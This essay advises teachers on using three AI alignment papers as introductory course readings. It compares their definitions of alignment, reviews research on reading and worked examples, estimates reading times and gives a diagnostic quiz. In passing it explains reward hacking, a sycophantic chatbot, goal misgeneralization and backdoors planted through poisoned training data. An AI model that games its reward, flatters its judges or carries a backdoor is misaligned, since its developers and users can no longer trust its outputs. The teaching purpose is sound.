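# Survey and open-problem papers as introductory reading in AI alignment courses

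## What surveys, open-problem papers and textbooks are each written to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. It draws mostly on machine learning (ML), in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The field is young, and courses and reading groups often introduce it with a long research paper instead of the textbook an older subject would have.

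A general machine learning (ML) course with one week for alignment has time for one text, or parts of two. Three papers are the usual candidates. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out four problems for ML researchers to work on. *AI Alignment*, a 2023 survey, covers the whole field. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 challenges and poses more than 200 research questions about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. None is a textbook, and they are not all the same kind of paper.

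### Three kinds of text

A survey paper classifies and summarises existing research in an area, with references to the originals. Its typical reader can already follow those originals and wants to know which to read. The material is therefore organised by category, and a method may get only its name, one sentence and a citation. Examples are short, and there are no exercises. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's announcement of the 2023 survey *AI Alignment* called it a "grab bag", and meant this kindly, because he had enjoyed the succinct explanations and found ideas that were new to him. A survey also goes out of date as fast as the literature it covers. *AI Alignment* is revised by its authors, who also maintain a website with tutorials and collections of papers.

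An open-problem paper lists unsolved research questions and argues that they are worth working on. It is written for researchers deciding what to do next, and partly to recruit them; Anwar and colleagues describe theirs as "a call to action". They also tell readers to take the challenges in any order, since each is self-contained. A teacher can therefore easily assign five pages on their own, but a later challenge cannot rely on what an earlier one explained. Their paper has research questions, each roughly the size of a dissertation, where a textbook would have exercises. Nobody has the answers, so a student who tries one and gets nowhere cannot tell whether the problem is her own understanding or the question itself.

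Open-problem papers become dated as people solve some problems and lose interest in others. Hendrycks and colleagues call their ranking of problems a snapshot and expect later work to move beyond it.

A textbook is written for learners. It introduces each idea after the ideas it depends on, and it includes worked examples and usually exercises. Readers need less prior knowledge because the textbook covers more of the background. A new edition takes years, and little in alignment is settled, so textbook authors have good reason to prefer the material that is.

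A sentence in the 2021 paper shows how an open-problem paper differs from a textbook. Hendrycks and colleagues write that most research on adversarial robustness, which means resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes, deals with an adversary who "can only perturb inputs subject to a small p-norm constraint". An ML researcher would need no further explanation. The phrase means that the attacker starts from an image *x* that the model classifies correctly and looks for a change *δ* such that the model gets *x* + *δ* wrong, while the size of the change, ‖*δ*‖ₚ, stays below a small bound *ε*. The value of *p* determines how size is measured. With *p* = 2 it is the ordinary length of *δ* as a vector, and with *p* = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel value. A textbook author would have to explain norms, show a picture before and after the attack, and then ask the student to find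 *δ* for a very small model. Hendrycks and colleagues use the sentence to introduce a complaint that the field relies too heavily on this one simplified problem, and a student who does not know what a norm is will miss the complaint as well as the definition.

### The 2016 model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, is an earlier model for the open-problem paper in this field. It was written to highlight a few safety problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and to review existing work on them. It covers only accidents, meaning cases in which a designer had some objective in mind but the resulting system produced harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is a household cleaning robot.

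*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a "landmark paper" and lists its five problems. Avoiding negative side effects means preventing incidental harm, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase on its way to the dirt. Avoiding reward hacking means preventing a robot from getting a high score through a shortcut. Scalable oversight means supervising a system when it is impractical to check its work properly every time. Safe exploration means letting a system try things out without causing a disaster, and robustness to distributional change means coping with surroundings unlike those of training. The robot example probably explains much of *Concrete Problems*' success as an introduction, because it lets a reader with no mathematics picture all five problems.

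John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also co-wrote the 2021 paper "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a revised and expanded collection of problems, with five years of hindsight. They kept robustness and parts of the material on objectives. They added problems that had arisen since, such as unplanned abilities that appear in very large models, and widened the scope to include the surroundings in which people use a system, including its exposure to cyberattacks.

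These labels are applied less consistently than the definitions above suggest. *Concrete Problems* is an open-problem paper, yet *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a survey and taxonomy of 170 papers, then compares three of its problems with real cases to see what the taxonomy leaves out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the 2021 paper a "complementary survey". Anwar and colleagues claim the most comprehensive treatment of LLM safety challenges to date, but say in their guide for readers that they do not attempt a comprehensive survey of any area. A sample page is a better guide for teachers than the label. Students will get an overview from a paper if most of the page's sentences report findings, but if most propose research to try, they will learn where knowledge stops and need an overview from another source.

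### The three papers

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | *AI Alignment* | Anwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Open-problem paper | Survey paper | Open-problem paper |
| Authors | Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman, Jacob Steinhardt | Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues | Usman Anwar, Abulhair Saparov and 40 others |
| Date | 2021 | October 2023, with later revisions | 2024 |
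| Place of publication | Preprint | Preprint, with a companion website | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, September 2024 |
| Length without references | About 13 pages, plus an appendix | Just under 60 pages | About 100 pages |
| Stated readership | "technical ML researchers" | AI researchers who do not know current alignment work | ML and language-processing researchers with the knowledge of a first-year graduate student; a wider audience for the part on society |
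| Stated use to beginners | Newcomers may do better with popular problems on which work can start at once | "a good starting point" | "an ideal educational resource for newcomers to the field" |

In the last row, a newcomer is a researcher who is new to safety. Anwar and colleagues say that they assume little background, but they do expect readers to know what an LLM is, what its architecture looks like and how developers train it. Hendrycks and colleagues address newcomers only on the choice of a research problem, which is a question for someone about to start a project. The survey comes closest to addressing students, since the abstract of a 2024 Chinese version gives its aim as being both comprehensive and friendly to beginners. All these statements describe what the writers intended, and they don't show whether an undergraduate can learn from the papers.

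### Terms that the papers take for granted

A few terms recur in all three papers or underlie their arguments, and most of them can be explained by describing how developers train a chatbot.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a measure based on human judgements. People compare answers from the model and mark the better one. Further training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that people preferred.

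The people cannot read every answer, so a second model scores the answers instead. This *reward model* learns from the human comparisons to predict how a human judge would rate an answer, and its predictions are sometimes wrong.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measured reward while failing at what the designers wanted to measure. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, which might learn to puncture its own bag and keep collecting the same dirt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "proxy gaming". They point out that a learned reward is especially vulnerable, because any system that maximises the scores has an incentive to find where they are wrong.

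*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. An example is a vacuum cleaner that was trained in bare rooms and is now used in a room with a vase.

In *goal misgeneralization*, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This can happen because two goals can earn the same reward in training. Doing what people want and winning their approval by any available means, for example, may look identical until circumstances change, and by then the system may have learned the wrong goal. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but books it to the wrong city.

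*Assurance* is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. Anwar and colleagues include tests of behaviour, explanations of a model's inner workings, scientific understanding of the system and the developer's adherence to responsible practice. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* reports an earlier scheme by Ortega and Maini that uses the word more loosely, to also cover control over a system, such as whether anyone can easily switch it off.

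### Three meanings of alignment

The term *alignment* causes the most trouble because the papers use it differently. If a teacher assigns two of them, students will use the word in two ways and be able to cite a source for each.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide ML safety into four problems: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering ML systems) and systemic safety (addressing hazards in the setting where people deploy those systems). They use "alignment" to mean building models that represent human values and safely optimise them.

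The 2023 survey treats robustness as part of alignment. It defines aligned systems broadly, as those that behave in line with human intentions and values, but acknowledges that no definition of alignment is universally accepted. It divides alignment into four objectives, abbreviated as RICE: robustness, interpretability (people can understand the system's reasoning), controllability (people can direct the system and intervene) and ethicality (the system respects society's norms and values).

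Anwar and colleagues define alignment most narrowly. A system is aligned if it is "trying" to behave as some human actor intends, whether or not it succeeds, and they take that actor to be the developer. They use separate terms for other properties, and call a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms.

We can apply all three schemes to one example. Somebody puts strips of tape on a stop sign, the image model in a self-driving car classifies it as a speed limit sign, and the car drives on.

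Hendrycks and colleagues would class this as a failure of adversarial robustness, not an alignment problem. They want more research on attacks of this type, since the tape is plainly visible and need not stay within any small bound *ε*. If a branch covered the sign instead, it would still be a robustness problem, but under their other heading, rare and unusual events. There they mention signs that are tilted or partly hidden and signs that a traffic officer holds upside down.

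A car's failure to recognise a doctored stop sign is an alignment failure by the survey's list of objectives, because the model was not robust and robustness is one of the four objectives. The survey also includes adversarial training (adding such doctored inputs to the training data) among the methods of alignment. But it describes its treatment of distribution shift as concerning the preservation of alignment properties, as opposed to capabilities, and a car that would have stopped if it had recognised the sign seems to have lost only a capability. A sharp student will notice that the survey supports both readings.

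For Anwar and colleagues, alignment depends on what the system is trying to do. Their paper is about LLMs, and an image model hardly tries to do anything, so it is fairer to treat the whole car as the system. The car was aligned, because it was trying to obey traffic signs, as its developer intended, and failed only through limited ability. It was also unsafe if the tape was a prank that nobody expected to hurt anyone. If the person with the tape wanted a crash, the verdict is less clear, because the paper's definition of safety does not consider intentional harm, even though Anwar and colleagues discuss deliberate attacks on LLMs at length.

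The right answer to the exam question "Is this an alignment failure?" therefore depends on the reading list. It can be no, yes with a reservation, or no for a different reason.

The disagreement is mostly about borderline cases. The three sources would largely agree about a chatbot that has learned to tell its human judges what they like to hear, true or not. Hendrycks and colleagues would class this as proxy gaming, which is in their alignment chapter. The survey places it under learning from feedback, one of its main divisions of alignment research. For Anwar and colleagues, the chatbot is misaligned so long as the developer wanted honest answers and the system is pursuing approval. Reward hacking of this kind is therefore a safer first example than anything to do with robustness.

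The two papers classify goal misgeneralization differently. The 2021 paper covers it under robustness, with the example of an assistant that books the wrong flight, while the survey treats it as a central problem of alignment.

The three definitions also differ on whose intentions count. If a developer builds a system to talk pensioners out of their savings and it does so, it is aligned under the definition of Anwar and colleagues. They accept this implication, noting that alignment can make a system more dangerous if that is what the developer intends. By the survey's standard, the system fails on ethicality. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it aligned either, since they mean alignment with human values at large. They begin their discussion of alignment with the worry that companies that do not solely pursue the public interest may set the goals.

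Each definition seems to suit its paper's purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues were proposing problems for ML researchers to work on, and robustness was already a long-standing research area with its own benchmarks, so it made sense to keep it as a single category. A survey needs a heading broad enough to cover all the work in its field. Anwar and colleagues say they fixed the developer's intent to simplify their discussion, which they could do because "safety" and "assurance" covered what the narrow definition left out.

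For a single week of teaching, the narrow definition is probably the most useful of the three because it separates what a system is trying to do from whether it does harm, two questions that beginners tend to merge. Students also need to ask each time whose intent is at issue. A teacher who assigns two of the papers can have students sort the stop sign, the flattering chatbot and the pension fraud under both definitions before they read further.

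## Checking what students must already know and how long the reading takes

Before assigning a long paper, a teacher should check whether students know enough to follow it and have time to read it. Students who lack the background also read more slowly, so it makes sense to check their prior knowledge first.

### What gaps in a text do to readers

Research papers leave out steps that their usual readers can supply. Psychologists study the effect of such gaps by writing several versions of a text, some of which spell out more than others. They call a text coherent, or cohesive, if it makes the connections between its sentences and ideas explicit.

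In the best-known experiments, reported in *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara and colleagues (1996) gave science texts to school students. The sample sizes and text lengths given here come from Felicelli's (2011) summary of the same title. In the first experiment, 36 students each read one of three versions of a biology textbook passage: the 590-word original, an 821-word version with added information to clarify the subtopics, or a 1,167-word version with further explanation of how the concepts were connected. Students who read the 821-word version did better on the questions afterwards than those who read the original. The longest version did not always improve on the middle one, possibly because its length made it harder for weaker readers.

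The second experiment had 56 students and four versions of a text on heart disease. McNamara and colleagues independently varied how clearly each sentence followed from the last and how explicit the text as a whole was about its structure and background. For example, they replaced vague pronouns with nouns and described unfamiliar concepts in terms of familiar ones. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the explicit text, while those who knew a lot did better with the text that left gaps. McNamara and colleagues argue that the more knowledgeable students did better because they had to work out the missing connections themselves.

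The result depended on the kind of test, appearing when students had to draw inferences, solve new problems or sort key terms into groups. Free recall and questions about single sentences mostly measured more superficial understanding. Asking students to list the four objectives in the 2023 survey *AI Alignment* will therefore show little about whether they understood the paper. Asking them which objective a new example violates is a better test.

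With 56 students across four versions, each version had only about 14 readers, and fewer once they were divided by prior knowledge. *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, including McNamara, 2020) tested 511 high school students and did not find the same pattern. Each student took a reading assessment on either ecosystems or women's suffrage and was randomly assigned high- or low-cohesion texts. On ecosystems, students averaged 15.2 points out of 33 with the high-cohesion texts and 15.0 with the low-cohesion texts. On suffrage, the averages were 11.2 and 11.4. After accounting for prior knowledge, cohesion made a small difference on suffrage, but students with more knowledge did not benefit from the low-cohesion texts on either topic.

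McCarthy and colleagues offer some possible reasons. They had edited the texts as a whole, without checking whether the edits affected the passages the questions were about. The assessment also led students through the material in steps, which may have made up for gaps in the texts. Reading skill may also matter. In an experiment with college students, the text with gaps helped only less skilled readers who knew the subject. Skilled readers who knew the subject did better with the explicit text.

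Prior knowledge strongly predicted scores in the 2020 study. For ecosystems, the best predictor was conceptual knowledge, which students showed by applying what they knew. Knowledge of basic facts came next and vocabulary last. This is a reason to be careful with glossaries, because a student who has memorised the definition of distribution shift may still not recognise a case of it.

Bianca Simonsmeier and her co-authors combined 8,776 results from studies of prior knowledge and learning, and found a correlation of 0.534 between what learners knew before instruction and what they knew after it. The square of that correlation is about 0.29, so differences at the start account for roughly 29% of the variation at the end. Students who start ahead therefore tend to finish ahead, but the correlation doesn't show that they learn more during instruction, and it leaves plenty of room for teaching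 to make a difference.

No known experiment of this kind has used alignment texts, and the ones above mostly used school students and short passages. The finding for beginners probably carries over best, because a reader who doesn't know what a reward model is can't work out an unstated fact about one. It is much less certain that gaps in a text help students who already know the subject, so the possible benefit is a poor reason to assign them a difficult paper.

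### Worked examples, and when to stop using them

A second line of research concerns worked examples. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reprints a simple one. The problem is to find the probability of drawing a red ball and then a white one, without replacement, from a box of three red balls and two white ones. In the solution, the chance of red on the first draw is 3/5. Four balls remain, two of them white, so the chance of white on the second draw is 2/4. Multiplying the two gives 6/20, or 3/10. The learner sees every step and then tries a similar problem alone.

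John Sweller and Graham Cooper published five experiments in 1985 that started much of this research. The first compared mathematics students in Year 9, Year 11 and university. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different methods. Sweller and Cooper had hypothesised that skill in algebra depends on recognising many types of problem, and that searching for solutions in the conventional way slows students in learning those types.

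The other four experiments in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving* (1985) tested whether worked examples would help. Students got through the examples much faster than through ordinary problems, and afterwards they solved similar problems more quickly and with fewer mistakes. In notes on the paper, Matuschak puts the gain at roughly half the solution time and a fifth of the errors, for the same amount of study. But the gain was confined to problems with the same structure as the examples, and according to Matuschak, even modest changes to a problem removed it.

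The layout of an example also matters. Atkinson and colleagues describe an experiment on circle geometry by Tarmizi and Sweller, in which some students solved every problem themselves and others received six pairs of problems with the first of each pair already solved. The worked examples gave no advantage, and the first group was faster on the test. The diagram and the explanation were separate, so students had to keep looking from one to the other. When Tarmizi and Sweller put the explanation inside the diagram, worked examples beat ordinary practice again. Ward and Sweller later found similar results with high school physics homework.

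Cross-references in long papers often divide a reader's attention. One short paragraph in the introduction to *AI Alignment* contains six pointers to other sections and one to a table. Experienced readers ignore most of them, but beginners don't know which are safe to ignore. A teacher can help by crossing out the ones students don't need.

None of the three alignment papers has the kind of worked example these researchers tested, so the teacher has to write one. An example for reward hacking could be a robot vacuum cleaner that gets one point for each gram of dirt it collects, in a room that contains 20 grams.

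1. If the robot cleans the room once, it earns 20 points and the floor is clean.
2. If it then empties its bag onto the floor and collects the same dirt again, and does this four times, it earns 5 × 20 = 100 points. The floor is no cleaner than it was after the first pass.
3. Training that favours high scores therefore favours the second behaviour. The designer wanted a clean floor but measured dirt collected.

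Students could then try a matching problem in which the designer changes the reward to one point for each gram by which a camera's estimate of the dirt on the floor falls during the day. They would work out whether the robot can still cheat. It can, for example by sweeping the dirt under a rug or covering the lens. Since Sweller and Cooper's students had trouble with problems of a different structure, the next exercise should look quite different, such as a chatbot that earns points when users rate its answers highly. Atkinson and colleagues recommend using several examples for each type of problem and encouraging students to explain the steps to themselves.

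It is unclear how much of this applies to alignment, because most of the experiments used mathematics and science problems with a definite method and answer, such as calculating the size of a change to an image. Deciding whether an AI system is "trying" to do what its developer intended has no definite method or answer, and students probably need to argue about several cases before they can do it. The worked-example research is therefore a better guide to teaching the technical prerequisites than to teaching the debates.

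Worked examples and other help that benefits beginners can also stop helping, or even do harm, as learners come to know more. This is called the *expertise reversal effect*. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews research on it going back to the mid-1990s. The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a little at a time. A beginner needs the guidance to avoid being overwhelmed, but a more advanced student has to read it and compare it with what she already knows, only to find that it adds nothing.

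Many studies have examined the effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covered 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants.

The experiment closest to machine learning is probably *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), in which 93 students learned about statistical data analysis from an introductory text and a computer program. The half who counted as "experts" received an introductory text improved with examples and illustrations. The researchers also varied whether students received instructional explanations. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. The "experts" had only read a clearer introduction, so a good page of preparation might be enough to change how much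 explanation a student needs afterwards.

Removing help at the first sign of competence would still be a mistake. In *Effects of worked examples and algebra problem-solving skill*, Loring compared homework made up of worked examples with homework made up of problems, for 63 college students taking developmental algebra. Students of moderate skill made fewer errors during practice and reported less mental effort when they had worked examples. A student who has taken one ML course is probably at a similar skill level and would probably benefit from an example or two.

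When students' prior knowledge varies, the easiest approach is to put the worked example and the definitions on a separate sheet and let students who do well on a short quiz skip it. If the teacher inserts the explanations into the paper itself, everyone has to read them.

### Research papers as teaching texts

The experiments so far used textbook passages and exercises, not research papers. In 2005 Ayelet Baram-Tsabari and Anat Yarden gave 272 high school students one of two texts about the same biological research. Some read an adapted research article, which was simplified but kept the usual structure of a scientific paper, and others read a popular account. The two groups summarised the main ideas about equally well. Readers of the popular account understood the text better and disliked the task less, while readers of the adapted article showed better inquiry skills, such as criticising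 the research.

This suggests that the choice of reading for an alignment course depends on the week's purpose. If students only need to know what reward hacking is, a plain account will probably serve them better. A paper is worth its difficulty if they are supposed to learn how researchers argue. But the comparison is imperfect, because an adapted article reports one piece of research from question to result. Surveys and open-problem papers don't, so they give students little practice in judging evidence.

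The same limit applies to CREATE (Consider, Read, Elucidate hypotheses, Analyze and interpret the data, and Think of the next Experiment), a method that Sally Hoskins and colleagues developed for teaching biology from original papers. Students work through a paper slowly, diagram each experiment, interpret the data for themselves and propose a follow-up. Hoskins and colleagues reported in 2007 that their students became better at critical thinking over the course. But when Miriam Segura-Totten and Nancy Dalman compared CREATE with a more traditional way of discussing papers in 2013, they found no greater gain in critical thinking with CREATE. The benefit may come from close reading rather than from the particular procedure.

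CREATE would not suit any of the three alignment papers well, since they contain little data of their own to interpret, but a teacher could use it on one of the experiments they cite. Its last step, thinking of the next experiment, does suit an open-problem paper. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* already suggests research directions, and students could choose one and say what they would measure.

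Many students will now read a hard paper with a chatbot open beside it. In 2025, Pia Kreijkes and colleagues reported a randomised experiment with 405 students aged 14 and 15 in English schools. The students studied two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both, and took a test three days later. They understood and remembered more when they took notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they used the chatbot alone. Most still preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

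These were younger students reading school texts, and today's chatbots are better than the one they used. A graduate student stuck on a formula may gain more from asking for an explanation than a 14-year-old reading a short passage. But how much the students liked the tool was a poor guide to how much they learned from it, and there is little reason to think adults would judge this any better. It seems sensible to let students ask a chatbot about terms and background but have them write their own notes on the argument.

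### How many hours the papers take

Page counts are a poor measure of how much reading a paper takes, because page layouts differ. An ordinary page has about 600 words in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and *Foundational Challenges*, and about 750 in *AI Alignment*. Excluding references and the appendix, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* has about 7,800 words in 13 pages, *AI Alignment* has 43,000 in 57 pages, and *Foundational Challenges* has 60,000 in 100 pages. These totals are estimated from page counts and could easily be off by a tenth.

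The course workload estimator that Elizabeth Barre and Justin Esarey developed at Rice University is a useful source for reading speeds, which vary with the kind of text and the reason for reading it. For a text with many new concepts, it assumes about 130 words a minute if students read to understand, and about 65 if they also have to work with the ideas, for instance by evaluating the argument or solving problems. A student who only wants the main points might manage 250.

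Reading time in hours is the word count divided by the reading speed in words per minute, then divided by 60. At 130 words per minute, all 43,000 words of *AI Alignment* take about 331 minutes, or five and a half hours.

| Reading | Words (approx.) | Hours at 130 words a minute | Hours at 65 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, whole paper | 7,800 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| *AI Alignment*, whole paper | 43,000 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
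| Anwar and colleagues, whole paper | 60,000 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| *AI Alignment*, 15 pages | 11,250 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Anwar and colleagues, 15 pages | 9,000 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The 2021 paper is 15 pages long, so students with three hours to prepare for the week can read all of it carefully. In the same time, they could read 15 pages of either of the other two papers, but not the whole of either. Even at 250 words a minute, Anwar and colleagues' paper would take four hours, and a beginner who skimmed it at that speed would probably remember little more than the headings.

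The hours in the table are probably too low for students who lack a prerequisite. *AI Alignment* explains the two parts of reinforcement learning "within the framework of the Markov Reward Process" without defining the term in that passage. A student who doesn't know it might spend ten minutes learning that it is a mathematical model in which a system moves between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and collects rewards along the way. Six such interruptions would add an hour and nearly double the time for a 15-page excerpt from Anwar and colleagues.

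The teacher can easily predict some of those interruptions by marking every term in the excerpt that the course has not covered, and can then decide which ones matter to the argument. In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues remark that existing methods for "representation learning", which means learning a useful way to encode raw data such as images, do badly on unfamiliar anomalies. One sentence of explanation is enough here, because the student only needs to see why a detector trained on familiar things might miss a strange one. Students will need a longer explanation of the *p*-norm in the same paper to understand the complaint about it.

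Timing two or three students on one page of the excerpt also helps a teacher estimate the reading time. If the students take eight minutes to read a 600-word page, a 15-page excerpt from Anwar and colleagues will take them about two hours.

### A diagnostic quiz

The quiz below takes about 15 minutes. It should come at least a week before the reading, so the teacher has time to change the assignment, and should not count towards a grade. Most of the questions require students to apply an idea rather than define it, since conceptual knowledge was the better predictor in McCarthy and colleagues' study of ecosystems texts.

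1. During training, what does an ML program change about its model, and what is it trying to reduce? *(It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a measure of error called the loss.)*
2. An image model trained on summer photographs is right 97% of the time on new summer photographs and 70% of the time on winter ones. What is the most likely explanation? *(Distribution shift. The model did not just memorise its training photographs, because it did well on new ones from summer.)*
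3. An attacker changes two pixel values, one by 3 and the other by −4. What is the size of the change if *p* = 2, and if *p* = ∞? *(5, which is the square root of 9 + 16, and 4, which is the largest single change.)*
4. A delivery robot earns a point each time it records a parcel as delivered. Describe a way to score well without doing the job. *(It could record deliveries that it never made.)*
5. What does a language model learn to do before anyone trains it on human judgements of its answers? *(Predict the next piece of text, using a very large collection of writing.)*
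6. A forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 50 days. If the forecasts are well calibrated, on about how many of those days should it rain? *(35.)*

No one has tested whether these questions predict how well students understand the papers, so the results are only a rough guide. Which questions students miss matters more than how many they miss.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Most students miss 1 or 2 | Postpone the technical reading and teach these ideas first, from an introductory ML text with worked examples. If the alignment week cannot move, use the part of Anwar and colleagues' paper on society, which assumes only a general familiarity with LLMs. |
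| They miss only 3 | Explain norms with one worked example and a picture, or choose an excerpt that does not cover adversarial robustness. |
| They miss 4 | Work through the vacuum cleaner example in class before assigning anything on reward models or RLHF. |
| They miss 5 | Spend half an hour on how developers train an LLM before assigning a technical challenge from Anwar and colleagues. |
| They miss only 6 | Explain calibration before assigning the monitoring section of the 2021 paper. Other excerpts can go ahead. |
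| They get at least five right | Assign the excerpt without a compulsory handout. Ask students to supply a missing step in the argument, such as why a small *p*-norm limit excludes many realistic attacks. |
| The class is sharply divided | Assign everyone the same excerpt, with an optional sheet of definitions and worked examples. Students who missed the relevant questions should read the sheet first and could have a shorter excerpt, so that the total time is about the same. |

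## Teaching from Unsolved Problems in ML Safety (2021)

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues split their four problems into 14 parts and write two passages on each. A passage headed "Motivation" explains why the problem matters, and one headed "Directions" lists research to try.

| Problem | Parts | One of the paper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare and extreme events ("Black Swans"); adversarial attacks | In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading systems overreacted and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes |
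| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; calibration; honest outputs; backdoors; unexpected capabilities | A face-recognition lock admits an intruder who wears a particular piece of jewellery |
| Alignment | Specifying values; acting on them; proxy gaming; clarifying values; unintended consequences | A program in a boat-racing game scored highly by going the wrong way and hitting other boats |
| Systemic safety | Cybersecurity; better forecasting and decisions | Misunderstandings in the Cold War made nuclear weapons unsafe even though the weapons themselves were reliable |

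A footnote to the appendix of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" explains how the paper's four areas differ. Few students will find it there, so a teacher could put it on the first slide. The footnote uses a wet floor as an example of a hazard. A fan that dries the floor sooner is systemic safety, because it improves the surroundings. A warning sign is monitoring, because people who heed it keep off the floor. Robustness is the physical condition of the person who slips, since a young adult is less vulnerable than an old one. The paper describes alignment as making a system less hazardous in itself, but the footnote gives no wet-floor example for it. A teacher could use a cleaning robot that leaves no puddles.

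The paper is easy to excerpt because each pair of "Motivation" and "Directions" passages stands on its own. But it has no regular section on what researchers can already do about a problem, which a beginner would also expect to read. Under adversarial robustness, for example, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* suggests improving adversarial training and cites a paper, but doesn't explain that this means training a model on inputs altered to fool it. A student can learn why attacks matter and what researchers should study next, but still have little idea of how anyone defends a model now.

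A teacher can still use the pattern by handing out only a Motivation passage and asking students to propose directions. The passage on backdoors suits this well. An attacker plants a backdoor during training, for example by posting a few doctored pictures online where a developer will collect them, and the model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. Students might propose checking the training data or testing the model with many possible triggers. They can then compare their ideas with the paper's, which include detectors for poisoned data and contests between attackers and auditors.

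### What the calibration passage leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their passage on calibration with the person supervising an ML system, who must know when to trust it and when to overrule it. Someone who can't tell may defer to the system too often and give up too much control. A model's confidence estimates can help, but they are often too high. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often events happen, so when it gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time.

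In its Directions, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes calibration on data unlike the training data as the greater challenge. It also suggests that models should attach probabilities to whole written answers and give conditional forecasts, such as 60% if some other event happens and 25% if it does not.

A beginner therefore gets a reason, a definition and an example in about 250 words, but she still could not check whether a particular model is calibrated. One forecast is not enough to tell, because a dry day after a 70% forecast of rain is no surprise. Dietterich (2021) explains in lecture slides that nobody can measure the true probability for one case without many identical cases, so we have to use a set of cases instead. A common method is to group the forecasts by their stated probability and count how often the forecasts in each group came true. Here are invented results for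 200 days.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed share | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10 |
| 30% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 18 |

To get one number for the whole model, multiply each gap by the number of forecasts in its row, add up the results and divide by 200:

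(40 × 10 + 40 × 10 + 20 × 0 + 50 × 10 + 50 × 18) / 200 = 2,200 / 200 = 11 percentage points.

Researchers call this the *expected calibration error*, and a perfectly calibrated model would score 0. This model is overconfident at both ends. It rains less often than its high forecasts imply and more often than its low forecasts imply.

Some of the gaps could be luck. If the true chance of rain is 70%, we expect 35 rainy days out of 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of random spread) of about 3.2 days if the days are independent. A count of 30 is low but not unusual. If the true chance is 90%, we expect 45 rainy days with a standard deviation of about 2.1, and a count of 36 is more than four standard deviations below that. The last row is therefore much stronger evidence of overconfidence than the one above it.

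Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. It rained on 100 of the 200 days, so a model that gave a 50% chance every day would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The *Brier score* takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), so lower scores are better. Despite its poor calibration, the overconfident model scores 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 for the model that always gives a 50% chance. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, a participant's notes on the course that grew out of the paper's scheme, covers the Brier score right after defining the aim of calibration.

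### How the scheme grew into a course

In August 2022, TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (forum usernames) wrote in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* that researchers are unlikely to make much progress until they understand existing work, and that gaining that understanding is very difficult for people who are simply given a list of posts and papers. The 2021 paper has 210 references, and many of its Directions passages are close to such a list.

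Dan Hendrycks had spent eight months on the course, a project of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. It is for people who already know machine learning. Four of its seven sections are named after the paper's four problems. A background section and one on analysing hazards come before these four, and a section on existential risk, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's future, comes after. Each section has lectures, readings and assignments, and the organisers were still writing notes to go with them. The programming assignments cover the material on existing methods that the paper leaves out. Students implement methods from adversarial robustness and try to detect anomalies and backdoors.

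Hendrycks also changed the scheme as he taught it. He expanded the idea behind the wet-floor footnote into a full lecture on breaking risk into its components. Under monitoring, he added a lecture on transparency (understanding a model's inner workings) and included the detection of proxy gaming. Within a year he had moved honesty from monitoring, where the paper puts it, to alignment, so a teacher shouldn't mark students down for putting it in either category. He also gave cooperation between AI systems, which the paper mentioned only as an area that might emerge, its own lecture under systemic safety.

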